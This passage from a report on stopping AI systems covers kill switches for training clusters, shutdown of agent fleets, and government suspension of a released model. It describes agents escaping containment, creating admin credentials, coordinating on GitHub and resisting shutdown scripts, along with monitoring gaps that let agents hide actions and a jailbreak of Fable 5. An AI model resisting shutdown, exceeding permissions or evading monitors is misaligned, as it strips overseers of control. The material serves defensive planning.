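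To find the last clean backup, engineers need to know when the damage began. The transcripts METR received had only approximate start and end times, so METR had to reconstruct the time of each action. It tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. An error of an hour might lead a laboratory to restore a checkpoint saved just after the damage began. A witness's signatures help by limiting when an entry could have been added. An entry that is missing from the 13:00 root but present in the 14:00 root was added during that hour, even if the operator's clock was wrong.

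Training software can also log each checkpoint's hash at the time of saving. Engineers can then confirm that a checkpoint from before the first harmful entry has not changed since, though they still have to work out whether the model in it is sound.

Logging an action does not stop it. If an agent sends weights to an outside server, the laboratory can learn from a perfect log what it has lost and when. For slower failures, a log can help the laboratory detect them sooner, but only if someone reads it in time.

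Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers its customers a service that watches them, but it missed certificates issued without permission for one of its own services. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 such certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina put the certificates in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it produced so much noise that the company had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

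Cloudflare's staff saw a report on a public mailing list at 10:59 on September 3, 2025. They declared an incident 69 minutes later, and within 20 hours Fina had revoked every certificate that was still active. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. The logs had not helped the response start any sooner.

Noise would be at least as serious a problem with agents' logs, because nearly all the entries are routine. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes how the company's own automatic renewals filled the alerts it sent to customers. Reading the logs can also be slow. According to Aas, people trying to download whole logs overloaded Let's Encrypt's original databases, and the limits that protected the databases slowed the detection of bad certificates.

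Using AI to read the logs is faster but introduces other errors. METR spent about $400,000 in free computing credits over six days analyzing the transcripts, mostly with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. A laboratory that uses one model both to do the work and to read the logs has the same weakness.

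A few kinds of log entry should almost never appear, and these are easier to watch for. OpenAI's agents created their first administrator account in the repository at 20:28 on June 26, almost nine days before the crash led responders to open a security incident. In most systems, new administrator accounts are rare enough for a person to check each one, so an alert for them could have reached someone that evening.

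## Stopping a training cluster, and OpenAI's lockout of December 2024

An alert helps only if the person who receives it can stop the machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, so switching off one server leaves the rest running. A laboratory can interrupt a training cluster in five main places, from the software that schedules jobs to the building's electricity supply.

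### From the job scheduler to the building's power

The least disruptive way to stop a training job is through the job scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. It can signal the job to save a checkpoint and then quit, so almost no work is lost. The other methods usually stop the job abruptly, and it then has to restart from its last checkpoint. If a job on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours, plus the time to restart. The times in the table are rough estimates, because laboratories do not publish measurements.

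| Where | Who can act | Likely time | Training work lost | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Engineers with rights over the job | Seconds to minutes | Almost none, if the job saves first | The scheduler and control plane |
| Credentials | Security staff | Seconds to hours | None until the job next needs the credential | The login service |
| Network | Network engineers | Seconds to minutes | None if only outside links close | A separate route to the switches |
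| Machine power | Data center operators | Minutes | Everything since the last checkpoint | The management network |
| Building supply | Facility staff on site | Minutes, or hours if they must travel | Everything since the last checkpoint | Breakers beyond the backup batteries |

A gentle stop, which lets a job save its checkpoint before exiting, suits a buggy job better than a hostile job. The job keeps running while it saves, so if it is also sending weights to an outside server, the thief has extra minutes to copy them.

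Revoking credentials prevents an agent from starting new jobs or opening more files, but jobs already running continue. Some services also accept an old token until it expires, possibly hours later. Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that halts an agent and blocks the credentials it needs. It can only block credentials the operator knows about, and OpenAI's agents created new ones for themselves in July.

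Closing the cluster's outside connections is often the best first step, because it contains a leak and lets the training run continue. Cutting the links between the machines stops the run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In practice, responders combine methods. OpenAI says that on July 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers while evaluating an OpenAI model. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

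Operators can also switch off a server through a small management computer built into it, which works even if the server's main software has frozen. The management computer is usually on its own network, and operators have to keep that network and its passwords away from the agents.

Cutting the building's grid connection does not by itself stop the computers. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that batteries take over at once and run the equipment until diesel generators start. (NERC sets reliability standards for North America's power grid.) Staff therefore have to cut the power between the batteries and the computers. A central battery unit typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), so a 100 MW site would have 20 to 50 of them. Some sites use small batteries in each rack instead, and would need tens of thousands. Unless the building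 has an emergency circuit that disconnects all the batteries at once, cutting the power may be one of the slowest ways to stop the cluster.

### OpenAI's lockout

In 2024 OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used control plane. On December 11 its engineers rolled out a service to collect detailed measurements of those control planes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more resources to process in larger clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

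OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster and seen no problem. If the number of requests and the work per request both grow in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of the number of machines. A test cluster a tenth of the size would then have only a hundredth of the load.

The damage was also slow to appear. Programs in the clusters found one another through DNS, a kind of address book, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, so programs lost contact with one another only as those copies expired, over about 20 minutes. By then the rollout was nearly complete.

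| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | Rollout to the clusters begins |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause, and customers start to notice problems |
| 3:20 p.m. | Rollout reaches the last clusters |
| 4:36 p.m. | First cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | Last cluster recovers |

The engineers diagnosed the problem 25 minutes after the rollout began and three minutes after the first alerts. They knew they had to remove the new service, but the command to remove it had to pass through the control planes that the service was overloading. After the diagnosis, the first cluster took 80 minutes to recover and the last took 4 hours and 22 minutes, including the time to restart everything.

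The engineers simultaneously shrank clusters so that fewer machines sent requests, added control plane servers, and blocked network access to the administrative interface so that no new requests arrived. Together these steps eventually gave them enough control to delete the service. OpenAI does not report how much each step contributed. Blocking network access is an example of using one layer, the network, to help recover another, the control plane.

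A stop command sent through the system it is meant to stop can fail along with that system, even if nobody attacks the kill switch. The outage affected OpenAI's products, but agents that launched training jobs in a faulty loop could overload a research cluster's control plane in much the same way and disable the normal means of stopping them.

One of OpenAI's planned repairs could make emergency stops harder. Kubernetes can keep programs running for some time after the control plane fails, and OpenAI wanted to extend that time so that ChatGPT would survive a similar fault. A harmful training job would keep running too, and nobody could order it to stop. The company also promised "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the control plane that works under any conditions. A laboratory needs that route more if its jobs can run longer without the control plane.

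An emergency route can also fail. On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centers, after a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it. Facebook (2021) reports that its separate emergency network was also down and that the loss of DNS broke many of its internal tools. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, where physical security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them further. Facebook considered slower recovery from a rare outage an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. The delay is more serious if a harmful job keeps running while engineers travel, so a laboratory that relies on physical access should have someone with the right keys on site at all hours.

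### How often a shutdown fails when someone needs it

Engineers rate an emergency shutdown system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work at the moment someone uses it. An idle switch can break without anyone noticing, and it stays broken until the next test or the next emergency. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year and engineers test the switch every T years. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. Since the failure may come early or late in that period, it stays hidden for half the period on average. So

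**average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2**

With 0.1 hidden failures a year, yearly tests give a 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 probability that a stop fails, or one in 20. Monthly tests give about 0.004, or one in 240. The approximation works when λT is small and engineers repair faults promptly.

The formula also assumes that a test reveals every fault, but OpenAI's test on a smaller cluster missed one. Suppose monthly tests on a small cluster can reveal only nine-tenths of the faults, and the rest appear only in a full-size shutdown, which the laboratory never attempts. Over five years the average probability of failure becomes (0.09 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.01 × 5 ÷ 2), or about 0.029, seven times the figure for perfect monthly tests. One full-size shutdown a year would reduce it to about 0.009.

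Showing that a switch is reliable takes many trials. About 300 successful stops in a row would give 95% confidence that the switch fails less than once in 100 attempts. At one test a month, that would take 25 years. A company with hundreds of clusters could run the tests much faster by stopping each cluster once. But the results would be weaker evidence if all the clusters shared a fault, as many of OpenAI's did in December 2024.

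No leading AI laboratory appears to publish results like these. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited one company with running at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months and having a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Such a drill is good practice, but outsiders cannot estimate how reliable the company's switches are without the stopping times and the failures.

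Most public evidence therefore comes from real incidents. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the DNS filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but did not, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff have 30 minutes, a fifth of that time, to rule out a false alarm in the most serious cases.

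Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds a possible reason people can be slow to act on such alerts. OpenAI found that some earlier assessments had taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside world, when its requests had in fact gone out. Neither report explains why the automatic shutdown failed. A failure rate can't be calculated from one failure, but this one came less than a month after OpenAI named fully automatic shutdown as its goal.

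### Salem and Browns Ferry

Nuclear reactors have a longer record of emergency shutdowns, called scrams, in which control rods move into the reactor's core and stop the chain reaction. The US regulator has long required scram systems to be highly reliable, but some have still failed when operators needed them.

On February 22 and again on February 25, 1983, the automatic system at Salem Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, signaled an emergency shutdown, but neither of two circuit breakers opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that received the automatic signal. Poor maintenance had disabled both breakers, so the second did not serve as a backup.

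A similar breaker had already failed at Salem's other reactor on January 6, and workers then serviced the breakers at Unit 1. But NRC staff found that the work orders classified the job as unrelated to safety and needing no quality review. According to the NRC, nobody realized that the automatic scram had failed on February 22 until staff reexamined a computer printout on February 26. The manual shutdown had worked, which hid the fault, and the plant went into its second emergency with the same bad breakers. A laboratory could make the same mistake if an engineer stops a run by hand and nobody checks whether the automatic stop was triggered but failed.

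The breakers also had another release mechanism, which the automatic signal did not operate. After Salem, the NRC required affected plants to connect the automatic signal to it. All plants also had to test each release mechanism separately while the reactor was running, since a test of the whole system can pass even if one of them is broken.

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama began a routine manual scram, and 76 of the 185 control rods did not insert fully, according to the NRC. It took four scrams over 14 minutes to insert them all. Each rod's drive pushes out water as the rod moves, and the pipes that receive this water must be nearly empty. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, concluded that the pipes on one side were already almost full. The sensors meant to detect this were in a separate tank at the end of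 a long, narrow drain line, so water could build up in the pipes without triggering them. A single blockage could disable both part of the scram system and the safeguard meant to detect the problem.

These cases are good evidence that a shutdown system can stay broken for some time before anyone finds out, even in an industry with mandatory tests. NRC staff found 13 more events between February 1983 and December 1984 in which control rods failed to trip properly. The cases do not give a failure rate, because they are a few failures from a much larger number of scrams, most of which worked. Laboratories' switches are newer and have had far less outside scrutiny, so it would be optimistic to assume they fail less often.

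### Switches that stop unless someone renews them

A stop switch that relies on a command does not work if the command cannot get through. Engineers can instead make each machine run only while it keeps receiving permission, so that if the control plane fails, the machine stops by itself when its permission expires.

Browns Ferry's scram system partly worked this way. Electrically controlled air pressure held the scram valves shut, so a loss of electricity would open them and drive the rods in. The valves opened in 1980, but the water that the rods had to push out had nowhere to go. Reversing the default protects against a lost signal but not a stuck mechanism. The plant also had backup valves that worked by switching electricity on. A laboratory could similarly combine expiring permissions with a direct stop command.

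The length of the permission matters. Suppose OpenAI's training jobs had needed permission to keep running, renewed through the control planes that failed in December 2024. With one-hour permissions, an outage of more than four hours would have stopped every job on the affected clusters. Six-hour permissions renewed just before the outage would have let the jobs continue, but a harmful job could run for up to six hours after somebody decided not to renew its permission. Short permissions therefore need a very reliable renewal service, and each machine has to enforce the deadline with a clock that agents cannot change.

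The best-known proposal would build such a deadline into the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module that blocks an AI chip from running unless its software is up to date and, where required, its operating license is current. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would periodically issue a new license key. CNAS's main aim was to enforce export controls, for example by disabling smuggled chips, rather than to stop a laboratory's training run in an emergency. A chip with a month-long license could keep running for up to a month after someone decided to stop it, so emergency use would require much shorter licenses.

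CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, mainly because existing designs do not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a simpler version, delivered as a firmware update, which chips that already had certain common security features might be able to support within a year.

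In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most of the methods they surveyed for checking compliance with AI agreements needed years of research. They made an exception for a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in under two years. CNAS (2024) followed up its proposal in December with a working paper on hardware for securing the chip supply chain. In May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still listed this type of licensing as a future use, and in September 2026 Axios described CNAS's design as a proposal whose existing versions needed strengthening. Laboratories therefore cannot yet rely on this type of licensing to stop a cluster.

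A laboratory that only wants to stop its own agents may need less hardening than CNAS had in mind, because agents cannot normally take a chip out of its rack and open it. The laboratory would still have to keep the license-signing key out of the agents' reach.

### False stops, abuse and the power grid

False stops waste expensive computing time, and staff who have seen several may start ignoring alarms or disable the switch. The waste is tolerable if the laboratory saves checkpoints often. If each false stop loses half an hour of work and restarting takes an hour, one a week uses less than 1% of the cluster's time. A false stop also shows that the switch works, provided someone records how long the stop took. Keeping the staff's trust in the alarms is harder, and pausing one suspicious job is less likely to lose that trust than shutting down a whole cluster.

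Anyone who can stop a cluster can also sabotage it. An intruder could demand money to leave the cluster alone, and an agent could use the stop switch to shut down the system that monitors the agent. A laboratory can reduce these risks by keeping its monitors and logs where the switch cannot affect them. It can also let one person order a stop but require two to restart the work. A false order then delays the work but cannot destroy anything, as long as the checkpoints are safe.

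The danger of abuse is more serious with chip licenses, because one issuer might control the chips of many companies. A government could withhold licenses from a company it disliked, or a fault at the issuer could stop all of those chips. Someone would still have to decide who can refuse a renewal, even if, as CNAS argues, licensing needs no secret monitoring or insecure back doors. Longer licenses would give a company time to appeal and an issuer time to repair a fault, but they would also make it slower to stop the chips.

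Large, sudden stops can also disturb the power grid. When a big user disconnects, power plants briefly produce more electricity than is used, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused data centers to switch to backup power, removing about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid. PJM, which operates the grid there, called it the largest such event in its history. It brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed, and saw no significant effect on reliability. The data centers kept running, but a mass shutdown would affect the grid in the same way.

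One cluster stopping is therefore unlikely to cause a blackout on a grid of PJM's size, though the risk might be higher on a smaller or weaker grid. Grid operators also have trouble predicting how large data centers will behave. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC's modeling tools could not predict how 77% of the data center demand it evaluated would respond to a disturbance.

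A laboratory can avoid most of the sudden change by first closing outside connections and revoking access to storage while the machines continue to draw power, then switching the machines off in groups. A 1,000 MW site that shut down a twentieth of its machines every 30 seconds would take ten minutes, and each step would cut no more than 50 MW. Restarting needs similar care. Facebook brought its services back gradually in 2021 because a sudden return of tens of megawatts per data center could have damaged electrical systems. Its engineers had practiced this in drills that took whole data centers offline.

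US rules on these power swings are still being written. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for data centers and similar users by December 31 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Meanwhile, laboratories could agree with their grid operators on how quickly a site may disconnect in an emergency, so that nobody has to negotiate this while a harmful job is running.

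## Stopping a fleet of agents: shutdown experiments and completeness

Switching off a cluster stops the agents running on it, but their work may continue elsewhere. An agent can start other agents, schedule a job for next week or leave a program running on a rented server. Its credentials for outside services may also stay valid after its process ends. Some of its work may be on computers that belong to somebody else. In July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI could not switch off.

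*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple version of the problem, in which an operator terminates a supervising agent and the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. The paper suggests passing the stop signal down from each agent to its sub-agents, which works only if there is a record of which agent started which.

Agents can also leave behind accounts and files that unconnected agents later use. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking test 122 times with live internet access, and that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, one agent posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with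 other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left, and other agents found and used them. Ending the first agent's process would not have removed those accounts.

### An orderly stop

Qinghua Lu, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has outlined a coordinated shutdown for agents under test. In the design by Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, the test environment records everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions it uses. A shutdown controller then works from this record, which the agents cannot edit. For a large fleet, responders could proceed in this order:

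1. Block new launches, including automatic restarts and the accounts that rent cloud machines. Otherwise agents can start replacements while responders work through the list.
2. Revoke credentials, beginning with those that many agents share, and close outside connections.
3. End the processes, beginning with agents that can start others.
4. Search for remnants, such as scheduled jobs, saved instructions, changed settings and forgotten copies of the model, like the checkpoint OpenAI found on July 29.
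5. Have a separate system verify that no process, pending task or access remains.

The second step can reach agents that nobody has found. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This arrangement would not cover a password that an agent stole from another service. If agents have stolen a signing key, responders also have to replace the key.

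The third step can backfire. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when an agent stops sending it a regular signal. Responders have to disable that task before they end the agent, but in an emergency they may not know it exists. Closing the connections first at least limits what the task can do.

If poor records prevent responders from telling which jobs belong to the harmful agents, they may have to stop unrelated work too. This is usually worth the disruption when the other jobs have saved their checkpoints. Lu also recommends reviewing any saved data before work resumes. When OpenAI rebuilt its repository in July without understanding what its models had learned there, agents were back on the internet in less than two days.

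### The arithmetic of completeness

Suppose a laboratory tries to stop 10,000 agents, and each attempt has a 99.9% chance of working. On average, ten agents survive. If the attempts are independent,

**chance that no agent survives = 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045**

or about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of stopping every agent, the laboratory would need each attempt to fail no more than about once in a million times. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million successful stops in a row. A company with a large fleet might collect that many from ordinary terminations, but they would be weak evidence about agents that are unusually hard to stop.

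Failures may also come in groups. If the agents run in 100 groups of 100, and each group either stops completely or not at all, the average number of survivors is still ten. But the chance of a complete stop rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Otherwise, at least 100 agents survive, perhaps because one part of the network never received the order.

Whether a few survivors matter depends mostly on whether they can multiply. Suppose each survivor can start one new agent every ten minutes, and the new agents do the same. Then

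**number of agents = survivors × 2^(minutes ÷ 10)**

Ten surviving agents grow back to 10,000 in about 100 minutes. If the laboratory raises its success rate per agent to 99.99%, one agent survives on average, and the fleet takes about 133 minutes to recover. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore gives responders about 33 more minutes.

Repeating the stop every hour would help more. The number of agents grows 64-fold in an hour, and each new attempt would cut it a thousandfold. This assumes that each attempt has an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each agent. In practice, an agent may have survived the first attempt because it was missing from the list, and a second attempt with the same list would miss it too.

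Blocking launches and revoking shared credentials stops the fleet from growing. If ten agents survive, there will still be only ten, and responders have time to find them. Agents also share the computing power that runs the model, because even an agent whose program runs on a rented machine has to send requests to the model's servers. If only the laboratory has the weights, it can cut off every agent that uses the model by refusing those requests. Simple programs that the agents left behind would keep running, as would any agent that could switch to another company's model.

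### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost a large amount of money while its staff tried to repair a system that was still connected to the market. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which incoming orders activated on August 1.

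Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that kept count without retesting the function, so this time it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute.

In trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Disconnecting the whole system would have stopped the orders from all eight servers, even before anyone understood the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

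Knight also had chances to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped orders when the account exceeded it. A second technician checking the installation might have noticed the missed server.

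A laboratory can apply the lesson by deciding in advance who may cut a fleet's shared access without waiting for a diagnosis. It may face harder cases than Knight's, because Knight's software did not act to avoid shutdown.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them. The best-known study is *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026) by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. They ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

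Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A model solved a list of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next time it ran the command, a script would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

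The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other.

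*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the study's highest figure, 97%, comes from runs in which the model had explicit instructions to allow shutdown. That figure is for the worst combination of model and prompt, not an average. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. That probably explains how a figure could exceed Grok 4's 72%. This is also awkward for developers, who would normally put a safety rule in the system prompt.

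Critics think the models were trying to finish their task, not preserve themselves. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by clarifying the instructions. As Thorstad reports, resistance disappeared in three leading models when they were told to allow the shutdown by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models wanted to survive.

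The critics' explanation seems better for these experiments. Thorstad adds that the study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the trouble after clear instructions came from one model. But under either explanation, an agent that disables a shutdown script is a problem for the person trying to stop it, even if it did so to finish its math problems.

### Newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. It used six kinds of request, such as a direct order to stop or a warning that the token budget was nearly gone, at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

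Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. If compliance were the only means of stopping the agents, even a 0.3% failure rate would leave 30 still running in a fleet of 10,000.

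Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0.0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some suspicion of stop requests is sensible, because anyone might fake one. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Stop orders therefore need signatures to keep them from becoming an easy means of sabotage.

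In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the signed request was genuine. One Kimi agent asked for a delay because its repair was finished but not yet submitted, which fits the critics' view that unfinished work is a major cause of noncompliance. Other agents kept working without giving a reason, so an operator who watches only for refusals would miss them.

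The results don't show how these models would treat a switch they could tamper with. Biyani and colleagues tested replies to a shutdown request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have counted as fully compliant. They also tested only goals that came from the task, so a model with harmful goals from its training might behave differently.

### Switches outside the agent's reach

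These findings matter much less when an operator can stop an agent without its cooperation. Perez points out that a model can only produce output, and that an ordinary program turns the output into actions. That program holds the credentials and sends the commands, so an operator can close its accounts or cut its connection regardless of what the model writes. Palisade's script was different because the models could interfere with it from inside their working environment.

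A cooperative agent can still help by saving its work and listing the jobs it has started, so that less work is lost and remnants are easier to find. But responders should be able to finish the shutdown without its help. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Sentry, an Nvidia hardware design that monitors agents from a system separate from the machine they run on. Nvidia states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

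The hard part is keeping such a switch out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a cluster in July, so they would have had access to any stop command that depended on those rights. An agent could also try to persuade the person who controls the switch.

### METR's assessment of unauthorized deployments

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR found that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them survive a determined shutdown. METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

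The agents were strong engineers but much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a fleet would need to survive a determined search. METR also found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

METR had unusually good access, including to the models' raw reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could withdraw silently or redact information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly supported nor important to the conclusion. The assessment is useful evidence about early 2026, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year.

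OpenAI's July incident is the closest thing to a real test. The first shutdown, on July 5, failed within three days. The second took about ten days to reach the last known checkpoint, but it appears to have held, which is consistent with METR's conclusion. The incident is weaker evidence about a fleet whose main aim is to keep running, because these agents had mostly been trying to fool a scorer. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack. METR therefore did not examine how complete the later shutdown was.

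A further METR exercise at OpenAI, published on October 22, found monitoring gaps that would make survivors harder to find. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system could check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models at GPT-5.5's level or above. If a fleet of 10,000 agents had the same coverage and each agent produced equal traffic, the traffic of 600 to 2,500 agents would go unmonitored, far more than that of the ten survivors in the earlier calculation.

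METR also found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents, and a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the repairs. Responders looking for agents still running after a shutdown should therefore also check records that do not come from the monitoring system, such as which chips are busy, which machines are sending traffic and which credentials are still in use.

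## Switching off a released model: the Claude suspension of June 2026 and the AI Kill Switch Act

After a company releases a model, outside customers use it too, and a government may want it stopped when the company does not. On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defending software.

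### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about the jailbreak on June 11.

Accounts differ on the deadline that followed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the clearest sequence, citing a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still available when the deadline passed at 2:30. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer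 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the written order. That conflicts with the Axios sequence and with Anthropic's later description of the order as taking effect immediately.

The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without a license from the Commerce Department. It applied worldwide and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

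The programmer Simon Willison happened to time the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The model was still replying just before 9:58 p.m., and at 9:59 the script received an error. The error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and nearly nine hours after the phone call.

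The technical work may have taken much less time. Anthropic's leaders kept talking to officials after learning that the controls were coming, and the company has not said publicly when it decided to comply. Willison also tested only one model through one service. Anthropic offers its models through other companies' clouds as well, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models.

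Bringing the models back took far longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, with access on cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

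### What users lost

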